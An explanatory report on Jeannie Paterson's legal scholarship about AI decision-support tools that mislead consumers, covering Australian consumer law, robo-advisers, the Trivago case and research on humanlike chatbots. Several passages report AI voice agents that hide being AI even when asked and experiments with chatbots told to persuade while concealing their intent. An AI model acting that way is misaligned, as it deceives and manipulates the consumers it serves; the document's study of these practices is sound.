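# Jeannie Paterson on algorithmic transparency and misleading AI in consumer decisions

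## What does Paterson mean by "misleading AI"?

Digital tools that help people decide what to buy can also mislead them. The Australian legal scholar Jeannie Marie Paterson calls this consumer protection problem "misleading AI". The tools range from price comparison sites to chatbots that recommend products. Consumer law has applied for decades to sellers who mislead buyers about goods. Paterson asks how well the same law works when consumers rely on software to help them choose and hold false beliefs about the software itself.

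Paterson is a law professor at the University of Melbourne who specialises in consumer protection. According to the university's *Professor Jeannie Paterson* page, she co-founded its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics and sat on the Australian government's AI advisory committee in 2024.

Paterson's main statement of the problem is "Misleading AI: Regulatory Strategies for Algorithmic Transparency in Technologies Augmenting Consumer Decision-Making". It appeared in the Loyola Consumer Law Review's *Symposium Issue 2022* (2023), so citations can give either year. In *Demystifying Consumer-Facing Fintech*, Paterson, Miller and Lyons (2023) raised a similar concern about financial technology ("fintech"), particularly automated tools for investing and budgeting. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) turned to undue influence,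 a doctrine of equity that protects people whose choices result from another's improper influence. Courts have generally applied it only between humans.

### The argument and the tools it covers

Paterson's article covers recommender systems (software that suggests items a user may like), comparison sites, voice assistants and chatbots, which can all be called "decision-support tools". Firms promote them as using "AI", "data" or "algorithms" to help consumers who face more information than they could sort through alone. The tools may use different techniques, but each stands between the consumer and the market and shapes what the consumer sees.

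Most consumer protection regimes contain broad, flexible prohibitions on misleading conduct. Paterson thinks these can, in principle, deal with AI tools that mislead, so on this view legislatures do not need to create a new wrong for AI. In practice, a breach can be hard to establish because the tools are opaque, change as they receive data, operate at scale and show different things to different users. Paterson therefore considers whether ideas from frameworks for ethical AI, mainly transparency and explanation, could supplement the law.

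Because the category is defined by function, it has extended easily to newer products. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes consumers who shop with ChatGPT and other AI agents, and companies such as Amazon that use lawsuits and technical barriers to stop them. It argues that American consumers have too little sophisticated digital help from third parties, which is almost the opposite of Paterson's concern. The two concerns are compatible, but a regulator who acted on only one could easily make the other worse. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, discussed new research on personalised advertising inside chatbots and on AI-generated summaries of customer reviews that lean towards the positive. Both are clearly the kind of practice Paterson had in mind.

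The meaning of "misleading AI" has also widened. A 2024 conference biography, *Jeannie Marie Paterson*, uses the phrase to cover misinformation and deep fake fraud as well, in which people use AI to deceive others, often criminally. This report uses the narrower sense from the article, which is about ordinary businesses and the tools they offer to consumers.

### Capacity, efficacy and identity

Paterson gives capacity, efficacy and identity as examples of what a tool can mislead its user about. Capacity is what the tool can do. A comparison site misleads visitors about its capacity if it searches twelve insurers but lets them think it searches the whole market. Efficacy is how well the tool does its job, for instance whether people who follow its recommendations get better products or save more. Identity is what the consumer is dealing with, most obviously whether it is a person or a machine.

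Capacity and efficacy are easy to confuse. An app may use machine learning to sort every payment its user makes, as advertised, and still not help that user save. An engineer with access to the design can check a claim about capacity, but testing a claim about efficacy requires results from actual users, preferably compared with results from people who did not use the tool.

All of these are errors about the tool rather than the goods. If a chatbot gives the wrong price for a kettle, it misleads the consumer only about that kettle, but a consumer who wrongly believes it has checked every retailer will rely on that belief in each purchase, even if every price it quotes is correct.

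### The prohibition in section 18

Australia's general prohibition on misleading conduct is section 18(1) of the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), which is Schedule 2 to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (2025). It forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is "misleading or deceptive" or likely to mislead or deceive, regardless of the technology a business uses.

*Self Care v Allergan* (2023), a High Court case about anti-wrinkle products, sets out how a court applies the ban on misleading conduct. The court first identifies exactly what conduct is complained about, then asks whether that conduct took place in trade or commerce. Next, it works out what meaning the conduct conveyed. Finally, it decides whether the conduct, with that meaning, was misleading or likely to mislead, that is, whether the conduct tended to lead people into error.

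The last two steps are objective. Where a business addresses the public, the court imagines an ordinary and reasonable member of the relevant group and considers the likely effect on that person's state of mind. This excludes people who are very ignorant or very knowledgeable and those with extreme or fanciful assumptions, but it allows for a range of reasonable reactions. The court looks at the whole communication and its setting rather than a phrase in isolation.

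A business can contravene section 18 even if it acts honestly and reasonably, as the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains. Some submitters to the review thought this harsh for firms whose AI systems "hallucinate", or generate false statements, and feared that small businesses would hesitate to adopt the technology. Treasury saw no reason to reconsider the rule. It gave the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf customer service chatbot. If the chatbot misleads customers, the business is liable to them, but it may be able to recover compensation from the supplier if the malfunction also breached the guarantee that the service would be fit for its purpose.

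Silence can also breach the section when the circumstances create a reasonable expectation that a business would disclose a fact if it existed. Treasury gives the example of a chatbot that recommends appliances from one retailer's range. The retailer does not necessarily mislead consumers if the chatbot fails to mention that a competitor sells the same appliance for less. But it may mislead them if it lets them reasonably expect the chatbot to compare prices across all businesses and the chatbot does not. A business need not disclose a fact merely because a consumer would find it useful, and nobody can reasonably expect it to disclose something it did not know.

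Under section 4, a representation about the future counts as misleading if the person making it lacks reasonable grounds. This is directly relevant to promises that an app will save its users money. Section 29 prohibits listed kinds of false or misleading representations, including those about the performance characteristics, uses or benefits of goods and services. These would often include claims about what a tool can do or how well it works.

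Section 19 exempts information providers from section 18 for what they publish in the course of their business. This matters to Paterson's subject because many decision-support tools do little except provide information. But the exemption does not cover advertisements, material promoting services of a kind the publisher supplies, or material published under an arrangement with a supplier of the goods in question. On a plain reading, then, the exemption does not protect a firm's claims about its own tool or a comparison site's listings under a deal with the sellers. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a recommendation from a chatbot whose operator has no commercial tie to the product.

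Financial products and services fall under a separate statute, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act 2001, whose provisions mirror those of the ACL. Investment advice is covered by the financial regime, which adds duties such as acting in the client's best interests. Budgeting apps typically do not count as financial services, so Paterson and colleagues place them under general consumer law.

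### Robo-advisers and budgeting apps

The 2023 chapter uses robo-advisers to illustrate Paterson's concern. These services give automated financial advice, usually about investments, without the direct involvement of a human adviser. Only around a fifth of Australian adults seek personal financial advice, probably because most people think it is too expensive. Robo-advisers are appealing because automation could make advice cheap, consistent and available on demand.

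A typical robo-adviser begins with a questionnaire about the consumer's goals, expectations and appetite for risk. The software uses the answers to build an investment profile of what the consumer wants and how much risk they can bear. An algorithm then matches this profile to one of the firm's existing portfolios and recommends it. If the consumer accepts, many services also manage the portfolio within the recommended limits, often using exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and need little active management. The firm commonly charges a percentage of the amount invested and requires a minimum investment.

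The matching step differs from what people expect. Paterson and colleagues report that it usually relied on an expert system, a set of rules that people had written by hand. One rule might assign the same cautious portfolio to everyone with a low tolerance for risk and a short time horizon. The robo-advisers they describe neither used neural networks to predict the share market nor devised a separate strategy for each client. Most also gave no advice on tax, savings or superannuation (Australia's retirement savings system), all of which a human planner might cover.

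Budgeting apps work in a similar way but collect more information about their users. They also start with a questionnaire, and they typically obtain the consumer's transaction data, either by copying it from bank accounts the consumer lets them access or through a data-sharing arrangement. The app sorts spending into categories, displays it on a dashboard and makes recommendations. Some apps also move money into savings, pay bills, monitor credit scores or suggest cheaper providers. Some may use natural language processing (software that interprets ordinary text) to recognise what a payment was for, but the apps mostly apply categories and rules that people set in advance.

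Most of these apps are free to use, so they earn money in other ways. The chapter lists targeted advertisements, referral fees, commissions on other firms' products, data sales (usually in aggregate) and, in some cases, a share of the money saved when the app finds a cheaper service. Robo-advisers are not necessarily neutral either, since a firm can write the rules behind its advice to take commissions into account.

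Whether silence about a commission breaches section 18 would depend on what the app had led its users to expect. Users would expect little neutrality from an app that openly promotes a partner's credit card, but much more from one that claims to find them the best deal, and the second case starts to resemble Treasury's appliance chatbot. This kind of error concerns whose interests the tool serves. It does not fit neatly under capacity, efficacy or identity, which is a good reason to treat Paterson's list as open.

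The chapter describes the market of mid-2023 and is not a reliable guide to what a particular robo-adviser or budgeting app runs on in late 2026. Its authors expected the tools to evolve and mentioned generative AI as one possibility. If a firm has since put a capable model behind its questionnaire, a claim that once exaggerated the tool's capacity may now be true, though that wouldn't show that the advice is good.

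### What the word "AI" leads people to believe

Some promoters described robo-advice as "trading with AI". Paterson and colleagues suggest that consumers might take this to mean that sophisticated machine learning would give them special insight into the share market, tailored to them. Consumers actually got a questionnaire and a ready-made portfolio. Paterson and colleagues make the same point about budgeting apps, which are often promoted as relying on AI but do not typically use many strands of data about the user to produce a personal savings plan.

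Under section 18 or its financial counterpart, the case would depend on what the promotion meant. The claim is true if an ordinary person would take "AI" to mean only that a computer does the work, but it was false for the tools in the chapter if that person would think the software learns from the market and from the individual client. A firm could reply that the label is literally accurate, because the chapter describes AI as a disputed category and its working definition includes natural language processing, which some budgeting apps may use. That reply would be of limited help, because the court considers what the promotion conveyed to its audience, not whether some definition would fit.

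The consumer would not necessarily win, as *Self Care v Allergan* shows. The seller had promoted a cream as an "instant Botox® alternative", and a lower court held that the phrase promised an effect as long-lasting as a Botox injection. The High Court held that reasonable consumers would not have understood it that way. A claim based only on the word "AI" could fail for the same reason, but a claim would be much stronger if the surrounding page promised advice unique to each customer. The chapter bases its argument on how the tools are promoted and how they work, and includes no survey of what buyers believed. The objective test does not strictly require a survey, but one would help show which of the two meanings ordinary consumers take from the promotions.

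Commercial lawyers now call this kind of exaggeration "AI-washing". The Corrs law firm briefing *AI-washing and cyber-washing* defines it as making misleading claims about a business's use of AI and warns that it may breach the ACL. *Contentious AI* (Taylor, Nolan and Henningsen, May 2026) reported that regulators had begun taking action against companies in the United States and that similar action could be expected in Australia.

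The label can also lead consumers to overestimate how well a tool works. Claims that automation is objective and consistent may make them overconfident in the advice and more likely to act on it. The research that Paterson and colleagues cite provides at best modest evidence that such tools improve people's finances. One study found that mobile apps changed how much attention users paid to their money and how they spent it. In a randomised trial by Stefan Angel, adolescents with a budgeting app checked their account balances more often than a control group, but the app had no significant effect on their financial knowledge.

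Users are badly placed to notice the gap. They turn to these tools because they lack skill in investing or budgeting, which also makes the advice hard for them to judge. Published rankings often focus on fees and ease of use, and some include sponsored content. The chapter calls automated advice a "credence good", a product whose quality buyers must largely take on trust. Because the advice is presented as personal, disappointed users have no obvious point of comparison and may blame a poor result on the market or bad luck.

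## Why is misleading AI hard to detect and prove?

A court can apply section 18 only after somebody has noticed a problem and gathered evidence of it. Paterson is concerned about four features of decision-support tools that can each make a problem harder to notice or prove: opacity, adaptivity, scale and personalisation.

### Four features that can hide a breach

A tool is opaque when outsiders cannot easily see how it reaches its output. The cause may be technical, since even specialists struggle to trace how a large machine-learning model arrived at a particular answer. It may also be commercial. Paterson and colleagues describe automated financial advice tools as highly opaque even though most run on fairly simple rules, because outsiders cannot tell what technology a firm uses or how it produces its recommendations. Suppose a budgeting app's ranking favours credit cards that pay the app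 a commission. A user who sees a plausible card cannot tell whether the app recommended it because of their spending habits or because of the commission.

Adaptive tools change as they receive data, so the version that misled a consumer may no longer exist when someone examines it. A shopping assistant might learn in March that people buy more when it describes a product as nearly sold out, then drop the phrase after an update in May. An investigator who tests it in June would need the firm's records or a customer's screenshot to find the problem. The 2023 chapter doesn't list adaptivity as a regulatory problem, which makes sense because the robo-advisers and budgeting apps it describes mostly followed rules written by people. Adaptivity matters more for newer tools, and Treasury lists the ability to learn and adapt, sometimes to an individual consumer, among the characteristics that may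 make AI riskier than older software.

Scale can hide a breach by spreading the loss across many people. An error that costs each of two million users 50 cents a month takes A$12 million a year from them, yet hardly anyone would complain about 50 cents. If people did complain, the firm or an ombudsman could struggle to review each piece of advice separately. Scale can also help investigators if they can get the tool's data, because a tool with millions of users generates a lot of data about what it did.

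Personalisation makes it hard for users to compare results. Paterson and colleagues imagine a robo-adviser that treats time off work to raise children as a sign of unstable employment. A parent who receives an unduly cautious portfolio does not know what the software would have recommended without the career break. Comparing portfolios with a friend would not show whether the break was the cause, because the friend's age, income and goals could explain any difference. Users therefore struggle to tell whether a bad result was bad luck, a systematic error or a breach of a legal duty.

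These problems can compound one another. A regulator could investigate a personalised tool by creating test accounts and varying one detail at a time. But if the tool adapts to each user's history, it may treat a new test account differently from one a customer has used for five years.

### Why buyers cannot judge the advice

Economists distinguish products by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect the colour of a shirt before paying and judge a restaurant meal after eating it. Paterson and colleagues class automated financial advice as a credence good, meaning that the buyer may remain unsure of its quality even after receiving it.

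An investor's robo-adviser portfolio might earn 4% in a year when the share market rises 7%. The gap could reflect high fees, poor advice or a sensible preference for low risk. To tell which, the investor would need to know what a competent adviser would have recommended to them, and nobody has produced that recommendation.

This weakens the ordinary checks on sellers. In *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, Dickinson (2025) argues that concern for reputation and the threat of litigation are the main deterrents to sharp practice. Government enforcement supplements them where buyers lack information or where suing costs too much. Customers who cannot recognise bad advice will not write bad reviews about it or sue, so more of the enforcement falls to regulators.

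Financial regulators have confirmed that existing duties apply to robo-advisers, and they expect firms to have someone who understands the algorithms and can review the advice. Paterson and colleagues point out that this leaves open what that person should look for. It is also unclear whether a robo-adviser that sorts clients into broad categories meets the legal requirement to give advice suited to the individual.

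The credence good argument applies more strongly to some decision-support tools than to others. A hotel comparison site, for example, makes claims about prices, which a patient user can check.

### What it took to prove the case against Trivago

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued the hotel comparison site Trivago in August 2018. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia found that the company had misled consumers about how it chose the offers it highlighted.

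Trivago claimed in television advertisements that it made finding "the ideal hotel for the best price" easy. For each hotel, its website displayed one offer in large green type, often with a higher price in red above it. Other offers appeared in smaller type or behind a "More Deals" button. The judge found that this layout represented the green offer as the cheapest for that hotel, or as more attractive than the others for some other reason. The red price appeared to show a saving, but it was sometimes for a more expensive category of room.

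Booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, whether or not the user booked. The sites bid the amount they would pay per click, and Trivago did not display offers with bids below a minimum. Its algorithm gave each offer a composite score and displayed the highest-scoring offer in green. The inputs included the room price, the booking site's bid, a "priority modifier" that adjusted the bid, and historical data on prices and clicks.

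Each side called a computer science expert, and the two experts agreed that the algorithm had chosen a higher-priced offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of the listings in their data. The data included some offers that Trivago had filtered out and never displayed. In 63.1% of listings, the green offer matched the cheapest or came within 1% of it, while in roughly one listing in nine it cost over 10% more. The experts also agreed that when the algorithm chose a more expensive offer over the cheapest one, the most common reason was a difference in the bids.

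The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, and Trivago's expert, Parkes, disagreed about how much weight Trivago's algorithm gave to each factor. Bajanov trained a machine-learning model to predict which offers had won on three dates in four cities. In this model, the bid had a relative importance of 53% to 59%, and the room price 1% or less. Parkes instead varied the inputs to Trivago's own algorithm and measured how the winner changed. By this method, the price was the most important factor, at 46% to 60%, followed by the bid, at 34% to 45%.

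Parkes explained the discrepancy by comparing it to renting an apartment. If rent matters so much that landlords in a neighbourhood must all charge about the same to attract any visitors, a study of which apartments people choose will suggest that rent hardly matters and natural light matters a great deal. Justice Moshinsky did not choose between the methods, because they measured different things. He noted that the bid was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures.

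This part of the case suggests that a breach would be hard to prove without expert help. Even two specialists with detailed information about the same algorithm could put the importance of price at 1% or 60% without either making a calculation error.

Parkes also tried to show that the green offers were better in ways other than price. He searched on three days in 2019, collecting samples of 27, 28 and 30 listings, and found a statistically significant tendency for the green offers to have better features, from a list that included free cancellation and breakfast. The algorithm did not use these features, so he inferred that booking sites bid more for better offers. The judge did not accept the inference. Neither expert could see how the booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not estimated what the features were worth.

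Trivago appealed to three judges of the Federal Court of Australia and lost in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky of the same court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. Trivago had argued for no more than A$15 million and the ACCC for at least A$90 million. Users had clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times during the period in question, and about 57 million of those clicks were on green offers that were not the cheapest for the hotel.

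According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, consumers overpaid by about A$38 million. That is around 67 cents for each of the 57 million clicks. The loss per booking would have been larger, since many clicks presumably led to no booking, but still usually too small to justify a lawsuit.

The Trivago case shows that a regulator can prove that an algorithm misled consumers. The ACCC could request information from the company, pay for expert analysis and pursue the case for more than three and a half years. Even then, some evidence was missing. The priority modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", supposedly a measure of the quality of a booking site's web page, but neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated it, and Trivago called none of its own staff to explain. The experts gave their oral evidence in closed court to protect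 commercial secrets. An ordinary consumer could hardly have assembled this case, although one who clicked "More Deals" could have seen that a particular green offer was not the cheapest.

Trivago's algorithm was also relatively easy to examine. None of the inputs that the experts listed described the individual user, so a sample of listings could represent what users generally saw. The court could also use the lowest price as an objective standard. But to examine a chatbot that recommends the "best" laptop after a long conversation, an investigator would have to reconstruct many different conversations and decide which laptop was best for each person.

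Changes to the website also complicated matters. The court divided the period into four parts and made separate findings for each, using screenshots agreed by the parties. From about 3 July 2018, Trivago published an explanation of its ranking, which mentioned that payments from booking sites played a role. The court found the green offers misleading both before and after this change, but found that Trivago had created a broader impression of an impartial and transparent comparison only up to 2 July. The explanation therefore seems to have helped with the broader impression, though it did not correct what the green offers conveyed. If a system adapts continuously, a court may have no such clear dates or agreed screenshots to work from.

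### Treasury's answer

In its October 2025 review, Treasury cited the Trivago penalty as an example of the ACL applying to an algorithm, and concluded overall that the law's protections are "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI. Paterson would agree with much of this, because she also thinks the prohibition on misleading conduct is broad enough. She and Treasury differ on whether difficulties of proof call for anything more.

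In Treasury's example, users of an appliance retailer's chatbot may reasonably expect it to check every shop's prices. A customer who buys a refrigerator for A$1,200 and never learns that another shop sells it for A$1,050 will not know there is anything to complain about. A customer who does find out must still show that the retailer created the expectation, which may depend on the wording of a conversation that only the retailer has kept. Treasury acknowledged that consumers may find it challenging to prove that an AI tool misled them by leaving something out, but considered that the burden of proof "remains appropriate" because it balances the interests of consumers and businesses.

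Treasury also pointed out that the burden of proof varies with the claim. Consumers who seek a remedy under the ACL's guarantees need only show that the product malfunctioned, not why. Those who seek damages in court must prove that the fault caused their loss, which Treasury thought fair given the larger sums at stake. Some submitters were interested in a directive then proposed in the European Union that would have required courts, in some circumstances, to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's failure. Others opposed any reversal of the usual burden. Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed such a presumption, and left the wider question of evidentiary burdens for complex software outside its review.

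Treasury responded to many of these concerns by saying that the difficulty is not unique to AI. It cited a 2023 survey of Australians who had recently had a problem with a purchase and taken action, 31% of whom had not yet resolved it. The figure supports Treasury's point that consumers struggle with ordinary products too. But everyone in that group had noticed that something was wrong, so the figure excludes the breaches that worry Paterson most, which are those consumers do not notice.

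Treasury reached a similar conclusion about the regulator's powers. Some submitters feared that a fast, widely used AI system could breach the law many times in a short period, and suggested new powers modelled on the takedown notices used for copyright and online safety. Treasury replied that the ACCC can already seek injunctions and issue public warnings, and found that AI did not require specific changes to the ACCC's powers. These powers are more useful for responding to a known breach than for finding one.

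Most submitters thought the existing protections against misleading conduct were adequate. AFIA, a finance industry body, told Treasury that the ACL's provisions on transparency and fairness sufficiently covered the risks of AI, and recommended monitoring them without adding AI-specific amendments. Consumer advocates wanted more, and CHOICE's *Joint Consumer Submission*, made with five other organisations, called for action on "known gaps" in the ACL and on uncertainty in both the law and AI itself. The Justice and Equity Centre, one of CHOICE's partners, said in its *Submission to Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024) that the group had given Treasury emerging examples of harm from AI in several industries, including energy retail. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) also treated AI-enabled products, from customer service chatbots to robot vacuums, as a distinct challenge.

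The review did not cover the parallel provisions for financial products and services. Its reassuring findings therefore do not apply to robo-advisers, the 2023 chapter's main example, though they do apply to most budgeting apps. Treasury said the findings could still inform later work on whether to harmonise the two sets of rules.

### Personalised messages and the reasonable consumer

Personalisation also raises a question about the legal test, which relies on an ordinary and reasonable member of the audience. American and European law use similar standards. Dickinson explains that US state laws refer to a "reasonable consumer", while European Union rules refer to an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

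The test works well when everyone sees roughly the same thing. In the Trivago case, the Federal Court of Australia accepted evidence from an economist, Slonim, that most people choosing a hotel take shortcuts to save time instead of comparing every option, and that many accept the first offer that meets their basic needs. This kind of evidence is helpful for a web page with one standard layout, but much less so if a system has selected a message because it is likely to work on a particular person, who may be unusually anxious or trusting.

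One response is to define the audience more narrowly. Dickinson describes scammers who show a fake celebrity endorsement only to people they have identified as that celebrity's fans. A court could ask how an ordinary fan would understand the endorsement. But if software writes a different message for each user, the audience may be one person. Courts can then look at the circumstances of the particular buyer and seller, as they do in disputes over face-to-face sales, but a regulator may have to prove many individual cases where it could once have proved a single case about a web page. Consumers are also often unaware that a business has tailored its prices or advertising to them, as *AI and Consumer Protection* notes.

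Dickinson doubts that online deception is fundamentally new. He thinks digital tools have made scams far cheaper to run without giving them any special power to deceive. His view is persuasive for plain falsehoods. A fake countdown timer is false whoever sees it, so a court does not need to know much about the viewer.

Cases are harder when the statements are true. An insurance chatbot might stress a policy's low premium to a user who seems worried about money and barely mention its high excess, the amount the customer must pay towards a claim. Some submitters told Treasury that misleading conduct is easier to establish for factual errors than for omissions or "evaluative errors", in which a business influences how a consumer makes a judgement. They thought subtle, personally targeted persuasion could be hard to bring within the law.

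The European Union's Digital Services Act instead prohibits interface designs that manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Dickinson objects that such a rule can catch truthful but especially persuasive offers, and that its vagueness leaves businesses unsure what they may do. The ban on unfair trading practices that the Australian government announced in October 2024 also targets manipulative online practices, so it faces the same objection.

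## Can an AI tool mislead by seeming human?

An AI tool with a humanlike voice, name and manner can mislead people into thinking it is a person, even if it never claims to be one. Paterson, Yvette Maker, Megan Richardson and Damian Clifford discussed this kind of anthropomorphic design in *The AI pretenders* (2022), a short article for the University of Melbourne.

Most codes of robot ethics say that machines should not mislead humans about what they are. A firm can formally comply by stating somewhere in its terms that its assistant is software. Paterson, Maker and colleagues doubt that this achieves much if the rest of the product is lifelike. Most people may not read or understand the statement, just as they may not read privacy policies, and the firm may not have adapted it for older people or consumers with disability. Similarly, courts applying section 18 consider the whole communication,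 not just the accurate sentence in it.

The article's main concern is that a friendly device will lead people to trust it too much and tell it too much when they know little about who controls it. The article suggests that a clunkier interface might protect users by reminding them that they are dealing with a machine. Designers could also use the human-like conversation to protect users, for example by having the assistant remind them to switch it off during private discussions. The article calls for firms to consult users about such changes. That seems wise, because a clunky voice assistant could be a real loss to someone who finds a screen hard to use.

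### The survey of digital assistant users

The same researchers surveyed 1,000 Australians about digital assistants. Just over half used an assistant or smart speaker at least occasionally. Almost a third of these users were moderately concerned about privacy, and almost a quarter were very or extremely concerned. Just under 30% of non-users gave privacy as one of their reasons for not using one.

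Users knew little about the controls available to them. Most (65.5%) did not know whether they could change the privacy settings, and another 11.1% said they could not.

These gaps in knowledge concern what a device can do. Someone can know that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is a machine without knowing how to stop it keeping recordings. The survey measured use and privacy concerns but did not compare people who had a lifelike assistant with people who had a mechanical one, so it cannot show that human-like design causes misplaced trust. The level of concern among users is arguably evidence against that claim. The authors described their analysis as early and acknowledged that the influence of human-like bots on trust was still poorly understood.

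Later experiments varied the chatbot's design. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) covered 2,400 people in several countries. Those who used the most human-like version of a chatbot rated it about 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than those who used the least human-like version rated theirs. As the title indicates, the effects on engagement and trust were less uniform.

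*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested which features make an AI agent seem human. Some participants dealt with "David", who had a photograph and wrote in a human-like way, while others dealt with "bot#15789", which had a picture of a computer and wrote in distant, procedural language. Other versions mixed these features. Writing style had the largest effect on how human the agent seemed, a photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and a human name alone had none. Regulators who wanted the clunkier interface that Paterson and her co-authors have in mind would probably achieve little by making firms rename their chatbots.

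### Mistaking a machine for a person

When an AI tool seems human, some people mistakenly believe they are dealing with a person. Others know it is a machine, but its warmth or fluency still sways them. Only the first case is an error about identity in Paterson's sense, and the law on misleading conduct suits it much better than the second.

A recent example is "Daniel", an AI voice agent that made property sales calls in Australia. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes how an ABC Radio host in Brisbane received such calls shortly before going on air and took several minutes to realise that "Daniel" was not a person. By this account, the system did not initially disclose that it was AI or that it was recording the call.

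"Daniel" is a sales caller rather than a decision-support tool, but section 18 applies to both. A consumer could argue that a natural voice using a man's first name suggests that a man is calling, and that not disclosing the automation reinforces this false impression. The business could reply that by 2026 a reasonable person expects some cold calls to be automated. That reply seems weak if the voice is good enough to fool a journalist for several minutes, though one listener's experience does not show how an ordinary listener would react. The centre did not name a company behind the calls or report any finding by a regulator.

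Jean Burgess, an associate director of the centre, explained that a firm can instruct a voice agent to stay in role and steer the conversation back to the sale. Such an agent may not clearly identify itself as AI, even when asked. If it said it was human, a court would not have to infer anything from its silence.

A New Zealand company took a different approach by having its voice agent, "Ben", introduce itself as an AI agent at the start of the call, as Gosavi (2026) reported in *Why a mysterious AI voice with a NZ accent has been cold-calling Kiwis*. One social media user still found it "quite convincing at first". This is only an anecdote, but it fits the worry that a lifelike AI can weaken the effect of even an early disclosure.

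Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, is a less straightforward case. In February 2026, customers complained that it had talked about its mother during phone calls. RNZ (2026) quoted one who gave a date of birth, to which Olive replied that its mother was born in the same year. Another described "fake banter" and imitation typing sounds.

A person, rather than a language model, appears to have written Olive's remarks about its mother. Woolworths said a team member wrote the birthday responses several years earlier to help Olive connect with customers, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*. The company removed them after the complaints. The mother was therefore a deliberate attempt to make Olive seem human, which makes it harder for the company to blame a malfunction.

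The lines probably didn't mislead anyone about what Olive was. The customers found them strange because they knew a machine was producing them, and an ordinary shopper would probably react the same way. It would be more serious if Olive had said it was a real person. The evidence that it did is a social media user's account of what their mother said about a call.

Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items, as Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, discussed in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). Such errors can breach section 18 whatever the assistant's personality. Gal adds that customers tend to trust and engage with human-like chatbots more, but are more dissatisfied when one fails than when a plainly mechanical chatbot does. If so, excessive warmth already hurts firms to some extent, at least when customers notice the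 failure.

### Does it help to say that a chatbot is a machine?

For years the best-known evidence was a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, in which purchases fell by about 80% when customers learned they were dealing with a chatbot. This suggests that firms may have a strong commercial reason not to tell customers. But some customers may have turned down a good offer because they disliked dealing with a machine, so the experiment does not show that nondisclosure had led customers into bad purchases. It also predates the spread of chatbots built on large language models.

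More recent experiments suggest otherwise, although most concern political opinions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

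In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults hold a live conversation about a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone used the same chatbot, but participants saw either no disclosure, a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, or that label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

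Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when participants also saw the instructions. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so it didn't fail because people overlooked it. It probably failed because it told them nothing new, since at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

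*The AI pretenders* raises the concern that people would overlook a disclosure or that a lifelike design would overwhelm it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr complicate this argument with their finding that people can read a disclosure, remember it and be just as easy to persuade. The fall in purchases in 2019 need not contradict that finding, because disclosure may matter a great deal to someone who takes "Daniel" for a man but very little to someone typing into a chat window.

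The results on disclosing persuasive intent look more promising, but they may not carry over to shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive from a large catalogue. They secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot, and their results differed widely:

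| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that displayed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

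Accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning and labels made promotion easier to spot, but they did not significantly reduce how many people chose a sponsored book. One possible reason the result differs from that of the political experiment is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's method and that it had been told to hide its goal, while the book buyers learned only that the chatbot would promote certain titles. Participants may also have cared less about which novel they received than about public policy.

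The experiment also suggests that a conversational format has little effect by itself. The difference between the search page and the chatbot that only displayed sponsored books first was not statistically significant. The large increase came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. They did not compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so the experiment does not show how much a human-like manner adds.

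### Undue influence without a human influencer

A claim that a consumer mistook a machine for a person fails if the consumer knew it was a machine. In later work, Paterson and Elise Bant examine undue influence, which can apply even if nobody has lied. The doctrine is part of equity, a body of law that developed to soften strict legal rules. For example, a court may set aside an elderly client's gift to a trusted solicitor unless the solicitor can show that the client made it freely. For relationships outside the recognised categories, the person seeking relief usually has to prove that the other party held a position of influence.

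AI assistants and companions bring this doctrine to mind because they offer expertise and personal attention, and use data about a person to help them decide. Paterson and Bant also note the difficulty that AI, unlike a human influencer, is not sentient and pursues human-defined purposes without understanding them.

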